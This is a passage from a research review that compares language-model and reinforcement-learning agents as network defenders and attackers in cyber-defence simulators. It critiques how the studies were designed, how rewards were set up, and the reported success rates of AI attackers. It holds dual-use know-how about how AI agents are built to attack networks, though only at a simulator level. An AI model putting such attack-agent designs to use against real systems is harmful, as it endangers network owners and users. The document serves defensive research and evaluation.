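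Their broader objection is that CAGE 4's reward consists of penalties for lost availability, as if every attacker wanted to stop people from working. Many real intruders want to steal data or stay hidden, and avoid disrupting anything. A defender that removed such an intruder but caused a short outage would lose points in CAGE 4, although most security teams would call that a success.

The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't fully explain the result. KEEP played against the same attacker under the same reward, and its losses hardly changed, so a competent defender can limit the damage under this reward. It is also unclear whether the language models made the network any more secure in exchange for the points they lost. A count of the hosts under red's control would have helped settle this, but Castro and colleagues published only the total reward, with no breakdown into blocked traffic,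 restored machines and successful attacks.

### How fair the comparison was

KEEP was trained in this simulator on the actual reward, while the language models had no training in it and no description of the reward. They were given the current mission phase, but not how much it raised the penalties.

To save tokens, the researchers also gave the models no memory of earlier alerts, so an agent that was busy when an alert arrived would have no record of it when free to act. KEEP's graph changes as the agent acts, which gives the agent at least some record of earlier events.

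The list of actions put the language models at a further disadvantage. Castro and colleagues left out the two actions that amount to doing nothing, Monitor because it runs automatically and Sleep to keep the agent active. KEEP used both heavily. A language model that judged an alert to be false still had to act, and it could sleep only if the adapter failed to parse its answer.

Finally, the prompt described how Restore and blocking traffic disrupt users. The researchers suspect that this wording led the models to avoid both actions, and the best model did avoid Restore. Without Restore, an attacker who has root access stays in place.

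Castro and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say it isn't fair to ask a general-purpose model to choose an action without the context a trained agent has. They expect that describing the reward, how long actions take and the attackers' strategies would raise the score, but they deliberately left this information out to keep the task realistic.

That defence justifies some of the choices, since a real incident responder has no table of penalties or description of the attacker's program. But a responder does know which systems matter most during a mission, keeps a log of earlier alerts, and can decide to wait. Giving the models a memory and the option of doing nothing would have made the experiment more realistic and probably raised their scores.

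The study's conclusion also claims more than its evidence supports. Castro and colleagues write that language-model agents can together protect a network with reasoning similar to that of a team of security operators. They tested no human operators, and in one of their conditions the network was better off without the agents. They did establish that a small model from 2024, with no memory and no practice, plays CAGE 4 far worse than a policy trained for the game.

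### What happens when the model gets a memory

The later tests mostly used the single-defender CAGE 2, and none used a current frontier model. The largest, *Context, Reasoning, and Hierarchy* (Bogdanov, Lung and colleagues, 2026), ran 3,475 episodes with six models. It notes that earlier work on language-model defenders, by Castro and colleagues and by Mohammadi, Davis and Kiely (*Leveraging Large Language Models for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, 2025), had not run controlled tests of how an agent's design affects its results. The 2026 study changed one part of the design at a time.

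The network has 13 hosts, an episode lasts 30 steps, and the scripted attacker does not respond to the defender. As in Castro and colleagues' study, the model starts afresh at every step and is told nothing about the reward values except that Restore carries a very high penalty. Unlike in that study, the list of actions includes Monitor.

The main addition is an ordinary program that keeps records for the model. It stores the first observation of each host as a baseline and then checks for new processes and services. It gives the model a short list of changed hosts, with the actions the defender has already taken on each. It marks a host as clean after a Restore and as unknown after a Remove. It also records the defender's own decoys so that they don't look like intrusions. A second summary lists earlier actions and the reasons the model gave for them.

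The table shows the average rewards for six of the twelve designs. "G3FP" is the study's label for a Gemini model, probably Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and "G2.5FL" is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| Design | Grok | Llama | Devstral | Qwen | G2.5FL | G3FP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observation only | −98.4 | −214.7 | −155.1 | −218.2 | −214.7 | −96.8 |
| Raw observation and list of changed hosts | −47.0 | −51.4 | −72.6 | −63.1 | −200.0 | −113.7 |
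| List of changed hosts and action history | −112.9 | −57.1 | −79.3 | −61.5 | −208.7 | −52.0 |
| Same, with self-criticism and step-by-step reasoning | −42.9 | −100.8 | −40.9 | −55.6 | −157.0 | −29.9 |
| Same notes, with two helper agents | −24.0 | −69.5 | −37.8 | −28.6 | −183.1 | −16.1 |
| Two helper agents, with self-criticism | −40.4 | −108.0 | −127.4 | −30.1 | −186.4 | −23.6 |

For comparison, a defender that does nothing scores −218.65, random actions score −154.06, and a simple hand-written rule scores −58.83. With only the raw observation, Llama, Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were barely better than no defence. Adding the list of changed hosts cut Llama's losses by 76%, without giving it any more information about the reward. This is good evidence that scores like those of Castro and colleagues depend heavily on what the adapter gives the model. It doesn't show how much GPT-4o-mini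 would have gained in CAGE 4, where five agents have to coordinate over 500 steps.

Most models improved again when they could consult two helpers. One helper examines a single host and reports what is wrong with it, and the other ranks up to three possible actions. The main agent makes the final choice. G3FP averaged −16.1 with this design over 25 episodes, with a standard deviation of only 3. That closes about 94% of the gap between doing nothing and the best published trained agent, which scores −3.47, but G3FP still lost more than four times as many points as that agent.

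The −3.47 is the score of the CAGE 2 competition winner, which combines PPO with a simple rule for placing decoys. The winner is hard to beat, but King and colleagues found that it could fail badly against slightly altered attackers. Bogdanov and colleagues tested their agents against only one attacker on one network layout. They also can't rule out that the models' training data included material about CAGE 2, although the prompts never name it.

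When the researchers made the main agent and both helpers question and criticise their own answers, all six models did worse than with the helpers alone and used about twice as many tokens. Devstral's score fell from −37.8 to −127.4. In one of its games, a helper recommended watching a suspicious machine instead of restoring it, and the main agent agreed. It restored the machine one step later, when the signs of intrusion were unmistakable, but the delay had already lost it points. Bogdanov and colleagues think that each agent's self-criticism adds qualifications that the next agent mistakes for evidence about the network, so caution builds up along the chain.

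### Letting the model practise

Even with a memory of the current game, a language model has far less experience than the trained agent. In *FORGE*, a companion study, Bogdanov, Lung and colleagues (2026) let language models learn from earlier CAGE 2 games without changing their weights. After a failed game, a second copy of the same model writes down rules or worked examples for next time. Several agents learn in parallel, and at the end of each stage they all receive the most successful agent's notes.

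This practice improved the average returns of agents built on four models by a factor of 1.7 to 7.7. It also beat Reflexion, an existing method in which each agent learns only from its own failures, by 29 to 72%. In the best case, only about 1% of games ended with a score below −100. Worked examples gave the highest returns for three of the four models. The weakest models improved most, so unfamiliarity with the game probably caused some of their original failures. These results, too, come from games against a single scripted attacker.

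People can also improve a language model's performance by revising its prompt. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2026) used an open model with eight billion parameters that had received extra training on cybersecurity text. They repeatedly revised its prompt, adding a structured sequence of considerations, until the model scored better in a modified version of CAGE 2. With the final prompt, it earned an average reward of about 70, on a different scale from the standard game. This was about 35% more than with the prompt from their earlier study, *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), in which the model guided the training of a PPO agent.

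In Tholl and colleagues' study, the language model beat reinforcement learning. They trained a standard PPO agent for 50,000 episodes, and its average score never stayed above that of a small network trained to copy the language model's choices. Castro and colleagues found the opposite, but Tholl and colleagues used a standard PPO agent instead of a competition entry like KEEP, and they shaped the language model's prompt using scores from the game. Because of that shaping, it would be misleading to call the model untrained, even though its weights never changed.

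None of these studies isolates the effect of telling Castro and colleagues' models the reward. A project at the telecoms company Orange comes closer, judging by its title. Orange's *Supplemental material to the paper From Zero-Shot to Reward-Aware* contains code, prompts and logs for a comparison of several models and prompting strategies with PPO. The tests use CybORG++, a revised version of the simulator, with a range of attackers and network layouts.

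### A win for language models on a different measure

The strongest result for language models without task-specific training comes from outside the CAGE challenges. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) tests defenders on Cyberwheel networks with 15, 100 and 1,010 hosts. In each network, a planner picks a subnet to defend for five steps, and an executor places a decoy there, isolates a host or does nothing. The paper compares a frozen Llama 3.3 70B in both roles with a pair of PPO policies trained separately for each network.

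When PPO defended, the scripted attacker took over another host in 5.3% of steps on the small network, 14.9% on the medium one and 18.0% on the large one. When Llama defended, it did so in 1.0 to 1.4% of steps on all three. The attacker reached its final goal in 15.2% of steps against PPO on the large network and never against Llama. Results depended on both the size and the choice of model. A three-billion-parameter Llama and a 70-billion-parameter model specialised in cybersecurity both did about as badly as PPO on the large network, although the cybersecurity model had done very well on the small one.

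Unlike Castro and colleagues' models, these models received a record of past alerts in every observation and were allowed to do nothing. But the test was small, with 20 episodes of 100 steps per condition and a single random seed.

The published measures also favour an aggressive defender. Doppalapudi and colleagues trained PPO on a reward that deducts 10 points for isolating a clean host, but they published attacker and defender success rates, not the total reward. A defender that isolated many clean hosts could do very well on those rates. In CAGE 4, that defender would lose points every time a user tried to work.

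## Language models against reinforcement learning as attackers of trained defenders

Trained defenders respond to what an attacker does, and NetSecGame lacked such an opponent. In *No One Architecture Fits All*, Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran language models and reinforcement-learning agents as attackers against H-MARL Expert in CAGE 4 and against trained defenders on two Cyberwheel networks. The reinforcement-learning attackers did far better than the language models in CAGE 4 and on the 100-host Cyberwheel network. On the 1,010-host network, they never succeeded, while the best language model succeeded in more than half its games.

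Three of the four researchers had already built a hybrid attacker, described in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026), but had tested it only in CAGE 4. A good result in one gym may mean that a kind of agent is better in general, or only that it suits that gym. Shaikh and colleagues therefore compared a pure reinforcement-learning attacker with a pure language-model attacker across several settings.

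### The same design with two kinds of player

Every attacker in the study has a planner and an executor. The planner sets goals, each of which specifies a tactic, a target zone and a risk level. The executor acts at every step.

In the trained version, one planner and one executor, both PPO policies, control up to six red agents and take each agent's zone as part of their input. Shaikh and colleagues trained three variants that differ in when the planner sets a new goal. The "fixed" variant sets one every ten steps, the "event" variant also sets one early when something happens on the defender's side, and the "learned" variant estimates at each step whether a new goal is worth setting.

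In the other version, frozen language models serve as both planner and executor. The gpt-oss attacker uses OpenAI's open 120-billion-parameter model as the planner and the 20-billion-parameter one as the executor. The other two attackers each use a single model specialised in cybersecurity for both roles, either Foundation-Sec (eight billion parameters) or DeepHat (seven billion). All three attackers set a new goal every ten steps.

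Six attackers in three settings make 18 configurations, and each played 200 episodes. The settings differ in many ways at once:

| | CAGE 4 | Cyberwheel, 100 hosts | Cyberwheel, 1,010 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 32 to 128 | 100 | 1,010 |
| Movement between subnets | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Steps per episode | Up to 500 | 100 | 150 |
| Defender | H-MARL Expert | Hierarchical policy trained for 100-step games | Hierarchical policy trained for 150-step games |
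| Reward in the attacker's training | Whatever the defender loses | Points for every stage of the attack | Points for every stage of the attack |

All the defenders react to what they observe during a game but do not learn from one game to the next. The trained attackers had practised in each setting, whereas the language models had not played against any of the defenders before. In CAGE 4, the trained attackers' reward came directly from the defender's losses.

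An episode counts as a success if the attacker disrupts at least one host with the impact action or, in CAGE 4, the degrade action. This measure works in both gyms and does not depend on the rewards used in training. Rice and colleagues audited five published sets of CAGE 4 results, and this study was the only one that defined its measure, kept the reward out of it and recomputed the numbers from its own game records. They criticised the study for not identifying which copy of H-MARL Expert it used and for leaving out the random seeds.

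### The reversal

These are the success rates of the best attacker of each kind:

| Setting | Reinforcement learning | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4 | 78.5% | 18.0% |
| Cyberwheel, 100 hosts | 81.0% | 50.5% |
| Cyberwheel, 1,010 hosts | 0.0% | 55.0% |

Foundation-Sec was the best language model in every setting. With 200 episodes per configuration, each rate has a standard error below four percentage points, so chance variation in the evaluation episodes can't explain gaps this large.

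The language models did not improve on the large network. Foundation-Sec's rise from 50.5% to 55.0% is small enough to be due to chance, and gpt-oss fell from 33.5% to 19.5%. The language models moved ahead of the trained attackers because the trained attackers fell from 81% to zero. The main thing to explain is why their training failed on that network.

The three trained variants also differed. In CAGE 4, the learned schedule scored highest at 78.5%, followed by event at 72.0% and fixed at 68.5%. On 100 hosts the order reversed, with fixed at 81.0%, event at 62.5% and learned at 51.0%, nearly the same as Foundation-Sec. When the researchers scrambled the planner's goals in CAGE 4, the executor's actions did not change, so the differences between schedules there must come from the separately trained executors. Training the same design again could therefore move its score by about ten points.

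Shaikh and colleagues did not test a scripted attacker, but Singh and colleagues tested one against H-MARL Expert when they built that defender. The attacker, CAGE 4's standard script, follows a fixed table of probabilities and averaged 0.88 impacts per episode. In Shaikh and colleagues' games, Foundation-Sec averaged 0.70, gpt-oss 0.02, and the trained attackers between 2.27 and 2.34. The comparison is rough because the two groups ran their games separately, but the best language model seems to have done about as much damage as the script, and the trained attackers more than two and a half times as much.

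An attacker can also do serious damage against this defender without learning, though. Rice and colleagues rewrote the script's probabilities by hand so that it gained root access faster, returned to machines it already held and spent more time on the impact and degrade actions. H-MARL Expert's average score fell from −136 to −843. The trained attackers may owe much of what they learned to this simple preference for disruption over exploration.

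### Where each attacker stops

All 18 configurations discovered hosts, scanned them and compromised at least one machine in every episode. Compromising one machine is easy, however. In CAGE 4, red begins with a foothold in the undefended contractor network. On both Cyberwheel networks, DeepHat held exactly one compromised host per episode, as it would if it had never left its entry machine.

The differences appear at the next two stages, root access and impact. Since impact requires root access, dividing the share of episodes that reach impact by the share that reach root gives the chance of impact once an attacker has root:

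P(impact | root) = P(impact) / P(root)

Each cell below gives the share of episodes with root access, the share with impact, and this ratio:

| Attacker | CAGE 4 | 100 hosts | 1,010 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, fixed | 76.5%, 65.0%, **85%** | 89.0%, 81.0%, **91%** | 3.5%, 0%, **0%** |
| Trained, event | 81.0%, 67.5%, **83%** | 65.5%, 62.5%, **95%** | 0%, 0%, – |
| Trained, learned | 81.5%, 71.0%, **87%** | 60.0%, 51.0%, **85%** | 0%, 0%, – |
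| gpt-oss | 100%, 2.0%, **2%** | 55.0%, 33.5%, **61%** | 44.5%, 19.5%, **44%** |
| Foundation-Sec | 96.0%, 15.0%, **16%** | 85.0%, 50.5%, **59%** | 91.0%, 55.0%, **60%** |
| DeepHat | 20.0%, 0%, **0%** | 0%, 0%, – | 0%, 0%, – |

In CAGE 4, gpt-oss gained root in every episode and almost never did anything damaging with it. The trained attackers gained root less often, but when they did, they usually went on to impact. One reason may be that CAGE 4 rewards them for disruption but not for root access itself.

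The language models may have gained root on machines where the impact action doesn't work. According to *Impact*, a page of CAGE Challenge's official documentation, the action works only on servers in the two operational zones, because only they run the service it stops. A model that gains root on a contractor machine still counts as having reached the root stage, even though it is far from any valid target. Shaikh and colleagues don't break root access down by zone, so gpt-oss's 100% at that stage could come largely from the contractor network, which nobody defends.

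This can't be the whole explanation. Degrade doesn't need that service, and an attacker can use degrade on other hosts where it has root, yet gpt-oss succeeded with it in only 0.5% of episodes.

The defender also seems to have left enough time for an impact, which takes two steps. In Singh and colleagues' tests against the standard script, a compromised host stayed compromised for an average of 45 steps under H-MARL Expert. The most likely remaining explanation is that gpt-oss seldom attempted impacts, or attempted them on hosts where they could not work. A count of attempted impacts, including failed ones, would show which.

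The best trained attacker achieved an impact in 71% of episodes, which it could do only in a zone defended by H-MARL Expert. An attacker could also succeed by degrading a contractor machine without confronting H-MARL Expert, but at most 7.5% of the best attacker's episodes were successes through degrade alone.

DeepHat failed differently. It compromised an average of 7.81 hosts per episode in CAGE 4, more than any other attacker, but gained root on an average of only 0.21 hosts.

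On the 1,010-host network, the trained attackers discovered an average of 21 to 50 hosts per episode and held their entry machine, but they stopped before escalating their privileges. They could have tried to escalate on that machine without finding or moving to another host. The network didn't prevent escalation, since Foundation-Sec gained root there in 91% of episodes. A scripted attacker tested by Doppalapudi and colleagues, from the same laboratory, also regularly reached impact against a trained defender on 1,010 hosts. The two studies may have used different defenders, but a simple script would probably have beaten all three trained attackers on this network.

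### What the language models cost

Language-model attackers used between 102,000 and 217,000 tokens per episode in CAGE 4. The two that used the most tokens, gpt-oss and DeepHat, succeeded in at most 2% of games. On the Cyberwheel networks, Foundation-Sec used 29,000 to 51,000 tokens and succeeded in about half of its games.

Longer games account for much of this difference, since all of these figures come to a few hundred tokens per step. The number of tokens used per successful attack is a clearer comparison. Foundation-Sec used between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens per success in Cyberwheel and nearly 570,000 in CAGE 4, where gpt-oss used more than five million.

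The trained attackers used no tokens, but a separate attacker had to be trained for every schedule and setting. An organisation testing one network many times would spread that training over many games, but one that wanted a single test of an unfamiliar network would have to do all of it first.

### Reward density and prior knowledge

Shaikh and colleagues attribute the reversal to what each kind of agent learns from. They argue that reinforcement learning wins where dense (frequent) rewards lead the agent to escalation, while language models win on a large network where escalation depends on tactical knowledge that the reward doesn't provide. They recommend a trained policy in the first case and a capable language model with security training in the second.

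The reward-density half of this conflicts with their own description of the rewards. They call CAGE 4 densely rewarded, but there the attacker gains only what the defender loses, and the early stages of an attack earn nothing until they cause some disruption. In Cyberwheel the attacker earns points throughout:

| Stage | Points |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 1 |
| Port scan | 2 |
| Host discovery | 5 |
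| Lateral movement | 10 |
| Privilege escalation | 20 |
| Impact | 50 |

A further term rewards progress, with a weight of 50 for each host the attacker has impacted, 10 for each host where it has root and 1 for each host it can access. Gaining root on the entry machine is therefore worth about 30 points in total, and the attacker can do it without moving to another host. By the authors' rule, reinforcement learning should have done well here.

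The description of the reward is also the same for 100 hosts as for 1,010, yet the trained attackers succeeded in one setting and failed in the other. Reward density alone can't explain that difference, though it might matter in combination with something else, such as the number of hosts within reach.

The points for early stages may have kept the attackers from progressing to later ones. Each newly discovered host is worth five points and each scan two, so an attacker surrounded by dozens of hosts can collect a few hundred points without escalating. Escalating and then causing an impact on one machine yields about 130 points in two actions, far more per action, but a policy that settled into scanning early in training might rarely try it. The high number of discovered hosts fits this explanation, but it remains a guess without the attackers' action counts and training curves.

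Research on defenders gives another reason to doubt that denser rewards are better. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained defenders with several reward functions on networks of 2 to 50 machines, with 25 training runs for each condition. They scored every defender by how many machines the attacker compromised, whatever reward it had trained on. In one test on the largest network, the best possible score was an average of 0.9 compromised machines. All 25 runs reached this optimum when the reward was a point for every step with no machine compromised, but none of the runs with dense rewards did.

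A sparse reward that only punished the loss of the entire network also failed in every run. Bates and colleagues conclude that a reward must match the goal and occur often enough for the agent to learn from it. Their result doesn't transfer directly to attackers. A defender begins each game at or near its goal, an uncompromised network, and earns its point immediately, while an attacker begins far from its goal and may never happen to reach it.

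The prior-knowledge half of the explanation has more support, because the language models did well where ordinary security knowledge was enough and badly where they needed to know a rule specific to the simulator. Escalation is a standard step in real intrusions, and Foundation-Sec usually escalated on a network where three trained policies almost never did. The location of CAGE 4's valuable service is specific to that simulator, so a general model is unlikely to know it without being told.

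But DeepHat doesn't fit this account well. It is a security model nearly the same size as Foundation-Sec, yet it disrupted nothing in 600 games under the same conditions. The general-purpose gpt-oss beat it on both Cyberwheel networks. Security training evidently isn't sufficient, and the study doesn't show that it is necessary, because there is no version of Foundation-Sec without that training to compare. The Foundation-Sec model was also a variant built for step-by-step reasoning, which may have mattered more than its security knowledge. Doppalapudi and colleagues found similarly mixed results for defenders. When Foundation-Sec-8B defended 1,010 hosts, the attacker took another host in 1.85% of steps, compared with 4.60% for a general model of the same size, but the general model did better on 100 hosts.

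### What changed along with network size

The 1,010-host network may have tested the attacker at a smaller scale than its size suggests. *Zero Trust-Enabled Adaptive Incident Response using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Godin and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, describes Cyberwheel networks of these sizes. The larger has 20 subnets of about 50 hosts each, and the smaller has seven of about 14 each. If Shaikh and colleagues used the same layout, an attacker that can't leave its entry subnet could reach about 50 hosts, half the number in the entire 100-host network. The trained attackers' 21 to 50 discoveries per episode are consistent with this.

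CAGE 4 is also hard to classify by size. Shaikh and colleagues call it compact, but with 32 to 128 hosts it is about as large as the smaller Cyberwheel network.

The absence of routes between subnets may have helped the language models. An attacker that can't move between subnets has fewer ways to waste time, and the remaining sequence of escalation and impact is short and familiar. In CAGE 4, where an attacker has many places to go, gpt-oss and Foundation-Sec made much less use of their root access. The missing routes also make the study weak support for its warning that large enterprises are most exposed to language-model attackers, because few large enterprises have subnets that can't reach each other at all.

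The defenders also changed with network size. Lee and colleagues trained a hierarchical defender separately for each size and found that those for larger networks were much weaker, because they could pick a subnet but not the right host within it. The 1,010-host defender in Shaikh and colleagues' study may have had the same weakness, which would make Foundation-Sec's 55% less impressive and the trained attackers' failure more surprising.

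The defenders' available actions might be another reason the language models converted root access into impact more often in Cyberwheel. H-MARL Expert can use Restore to remove an attacker's root access, while the ordinary defenders in the laboratory's other Cyberwheel studies had no such action. If Shaikh and colleagues' defenders also lacked it, an attacker with root in Cyberwheel risked less by delaying.

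### Controls that would separate the causes

Each of these explanations predicts something different if one feature of the experiment changes and the rest stay the same:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hosts | Add hosts to the 100-host network, keeping its routes | Trained attackers get steadily worse |
| Missing routes | Connect the subnets of the 1,010-host network | Trained attackers recover, or language models fall back |
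| Episode length | Run all Cyberwheel games for 150 steps | Scores on 100 hosts change |
| Strength of the defender | Remove the defender, then use the same scripted one everywhere | The gap between settings shrinks |
| Reward | Train on 1,010 hosts with points for impact only, and in CAGE 4 with points for every stage | Root access rises on 1,010 hosts or falls in CAGE 4 |
| Too little training | Train longer, from several random seeds | Some runs learn to escalate |
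| Prior knowledge | Give the actions meaningless names | Language models lose most of their success |

The easiest test would be to add one rule to the trained attacker on the large network, telling it to escalate on any machine it controls. If it then went on to use the impact action, as trained attackers do elsewhere, it had only failed to learn to escalate, which a person can code in one line. The equivalent test for the language models in CAGE 4 would be to add a sentence to the prompt explaining where impact works. A large improvement would mean that they had lacked information about the game more than the ability to plan.

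Each trained score comes from one policy, so repeated training matters. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP on three random seeds with a repaired version of its training code, and the final scores differed by up to 127 points. Three separately trained attackers scored zero on 1,010 hosts, so a single unlucky run can't explain that result. But they shared a design and a reward, so all three could have failed for a reason that has little to do with reinforcement learning in general.

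None of these tests would show whether the trained attackers learned to attack networks or only to beat one particular defender. Showing that would require testing them against a defender they had never met, such as KEEP in place of H-MARL Expert. An attacker that kept most of its 78.5% against KEEP would have learned something more general. Lee and colleagues ran this kind of test on defenders. They trained them against an attacker that picked its targets at random, then tested them against two that searched the network systematically. The ordinary trained defenders got significantly worse on at least one security measure against both, and didn't change their mix of actions in response.

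The choice of language models limits the results in the other direction, because all three are open models and the best has eight billion parameters. Anthropic's *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities* (2026) describes Claude models that, by January 2026, could carry out multistage attacks on realistic simulated networks with dozens of hosts, using only standard open-source tools. A model that can do that would probably not hold root access for hundreds of steps without using it. The 18% in CAGE 4 is therefore a poor guide to how a current frontier model would do against H-MARL Expert.

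## Agents that combine a language model with reinforcement learning

A hybrid agent's high score doesn't by itself justify combining a language model with a trained policy, because either part might have scored as well alone. Testing this requires running each part separately, with the same information, the same available actions and a reward suited to that part. Most published hybrids include some comparison of this kind, but the agents compared usually differ in more than one way.

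### A language model that directs a trained attacker

*A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, May 2026) pairs a frozen language model with a controller trained by PPO and runs the hybrid against H-MARL Expert in CAGE 4. It comes from the same laboratory as the October comparison of attackers.

The language model is the planner. Every 20 steps, and whenever an action fails, it reads a summary of the hosts, services and access that the attacker has found so far. It returns an intent, which specifies a kind of action, a tactic, a target and how much risk to take. At every step, the controller receives the intent and the network state as numbers and picks one of ten kinds of action, such as a quiet scan, an exploit or an escalation. Ordinary code then turns this choice into a full command using the target in the intent,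 so the language model strongly influences where the attacker acts.

An action mask removes any choice that currently has no valid target, such as an escalation when the attacker has no host to escalate on. This stops the controller from wasting steps on those choices.

The controller's reward has four layers:

| Layer | Event | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The defender loses points | The same number |
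| Progress | Find a new host | 0.2 |
| Progress | Scan a host | 0.5 |
| Progress | Find a new subnet | 1 |
| Progress | Gain user access to a host | 5 |
| Progress | Gain root | 3 |
| Progress | Carry out an impact | 5 |
| Progress | First compromise in a defended subnet | 8 |
| Correct order | Exploit without scanning, or escalate without user access | −0.05 |
| Correct order | Attempt an impact without root | −0.1 |
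| Intent | Act in line with the intent | 1 |
| Intent | Depart from the intent | −0.3 |

If the last layer applies at every step, a controller could earn hundreds of points in a 500-step game just by following the language model's suggestions, far more than it could earn by compromising a few hosts.

Each attacker played 200 episodes. The main measure was the share of episodes in which the attacker compromised at least one host through its own exploits, so the machine where it starts doesn't count. The table also gives the average number of exploits, escalations and impacts each attacker attempted per episode. Some hybrids used Reflexion, in which the language model writes notes on each episode and reads them before the next.

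| Attacker | Episodes with a compromise | Attempts per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B with PPO | 100% | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with PPO and Reflexion | 99.5% | 2.7 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B with PPO | 94% | 11.6 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B with PPO and Reflexion | 91% | 18.8 |
| QwQ-32B alone | 30% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B alone | 13% | 1.5 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B alone | 6.5% | 108.7 |
| DeepHat-7B alone | 4% | 48.7 |
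| Qwen3-0.6B alone | 3.5% | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B alone | 1% | 5.5 |
| PPO alone | 0% | – |

The published table gives the second result as 99.99%, but 199 successes in 200 episodes is 99.5%. Shaikh, Bastian and Shah say they tested 14 language models alone, although they name only 13. The models missing from the table above compromised nothing.

A compromise rate of 100% also does not mean that an agent completed its attacks. Exploiting a host, gaining root and carrying out an impact takes at least three attack actions, and the Qwen3 hybrid with Reflexion attempted fewer than three per episode. It nearly always compromised a host but did little afterward. Shaikh, Bastian and Shah write that their hybrids reliably reached root and impact, but they publish no rates for either stage.

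### Whether the attacker needed both parts

Shaikh, Bastian and Shah conclude that neither language models nor reinforcement learning is sufficient alone, but their evidence against reinforcement learning is weak. The PPO-only agent spent nearly every step looking for new hosts and never attacked any successfully. This is weak evidence because they designed the reward for the hybrid and did not adjust it for PPO alone. They acknowledge that PPO could do better with its own reward.

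In the same group's October study, Shaikh and colleagues reached 78.5% in CAGE 4 with reinforcement learning alone, on a stricter measure that required disrupting a host.

The October result also undermines the explanation given in May, that PPO alone failed because rewards were too sparse. The October reward was even sparser, because it gave no points for the early stages of an attack. The October design differed in other ways too, such as controlling up to six red agents instead of one. PPO can therefore succeed in CAGE 4 without a language model, but the two studies don't show which change allowed it to.

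An attacker can beat 0% without a language model or training, since CAGE 4's standard script averaged nearly one impact per episode against the same defender. The PPO-only agent had ten kinds of action, and if it had the same mask as the hybrid, even random choices would probably have led to an exploit in a long game. A trained policy that never achieves one probably got stuck during training. Training ended once the reward stopped improving, after a minimum of 20,000 episodes. This rule may have made the problem worse, because a policy stuck on one action would satisfy it.

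The comparison with language models alone has a different flaw. Shaikh, Bastian and Shah describe the action mask only as part of the trained controller, so the language models may have played without it. Foundation-Sec's results suggest that this mattered. On its own, it attempted about 109 exploits, escalations and impacts per episode but compromised a host in only 13 of 200 episodes. Many of those attempts were probably impossible, such as exploits against hosts it had not scanned, and a mask would have blocked them.

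A mask would not have helped every model. QwQ-32B made little more than one attempt per episode and still broke in during 60 episodes, so it needed to attack more often. The Qwen3 models with four billion or more parameters never attempted an exploit.

Pairing the language models with the trained controller increased successful episodes from two to 200 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13 to 188 for Foundation-Sec. But the pairing added both a trained policy and, apparently, a mask, so these results don't show how much each contributed. Running the language models alone with the mask would separate the two effects.

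It is also unclear how much the hybrid gained from the language model's judgement. The best planner was a small general model that almost never succeeded alone, and it did slightly better than a security model more than four times its size. Giving the same trained controller random intents would test whether plan quality matters. If the success rate stayed near 100%, the controller would need only a supply of targets, which a short script could provide.

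#### Why the two studies give different compromise rates

Foundation-Sec compromised a host in 6.5% of episodes in May and 100% in October. DeepHat went from 4% to 100%. Much of this increase is probably due to a change in the measure. The May measure counted only hosts that the attacker broke into with its own exploits. The October measure seems to have included hosts that the attacker held for any reason, because DeepHat scored 100% even on the Cyberwheel networks, where it apparently never left its entry host.

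The definition may not fully explain the difference between the two rates, since DeepHat compromised nearly eight hosts per CAGE 4 episode in October. Using the model as both planner and executor may have made it a better attacker. The two rates therefore shouldn't be compared as measures of the same ability.

### Replacing one part of a defender

Doppalapudi and colleagues came closer to isolating the two roles in a Cyberwheel test. Besides the all-PPO and all-language-model defenders, they ran a hybrid in which a language model chose the subnet and the trained PPO executor chose the action. All three defenders had the same observations and actions and faced the same scripted attacker. In *Enhancing Cloud Network Resilience via a Robust LLM-Empowered Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026) divide the work the same way to defend cloud networks.

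These are the results with Llama 3.3 70B as the language model. Each cell gives the share of steps in which the attacker took over another host, followed by the share in which it carried out an impact:

| Planner and executor | 15 hosts | 100 hosts | 1,010 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and PPO | 5.3%, 1.2% | 14.9%, 5.1% | 18.0%, 15.2% |
| Llama and PPO | 7.2%, 16.5% | 12.0%, 3.2% | 11.8%, 9.3% |
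| Llama and Llama | 1.2%, 0.1% | 1.4%, 0.1% | 1.0%, 0% |

On the two larger networks, the hybrid was somewhat better than PPO alone and far worse than Llama alone. On the smallest network, it was worse than both, and the attacker carried out impacts more than 13 times as often as against PPO alone. Five of the six language models tested as planners let through more impacts than the PPO planner on this network. The PPO executor had learned to work with a PPO planner, and it may have performed badly when a language model chose subnets in a different pattern.

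On the largest network, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama produced identical results as planners, to the last published digit on all three measures. Every run used the same random seed, and the executor always took its most probable action. Either the three models chose the same subnets, or their choices did not affect the executor. In both cases, a better planner could not have improved the score.

Doppalapudi and colleagues conclude that a language model needs to control execution as well as planning. The results support this for the stronger models, but they did not test a PPO planner with a language-model executor. If that combination performed as well as Llama did in both roles, a language model would not be needed for planning.

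In the May attacker, the language model did well once a trained policy took over execution, but here the trained executor limited the language model's performance. Having a language model plan and a trained policy act is therefore a poor general rule, at least for networks and executors like these.

### Trained agents that advise a language model

In SecurityBot, described in *Depending on yourself when you should* (Yan, Zhang and Huang, 2024), GPT-3.5-turbo makes the decisions, and agents trained by reinforcement learning suggest actions to it. Yan and colleagues tested SecurityBot as both attacker and defender in the first CAGE challenge, which has 13 hosts, using episodes of 100 steps.

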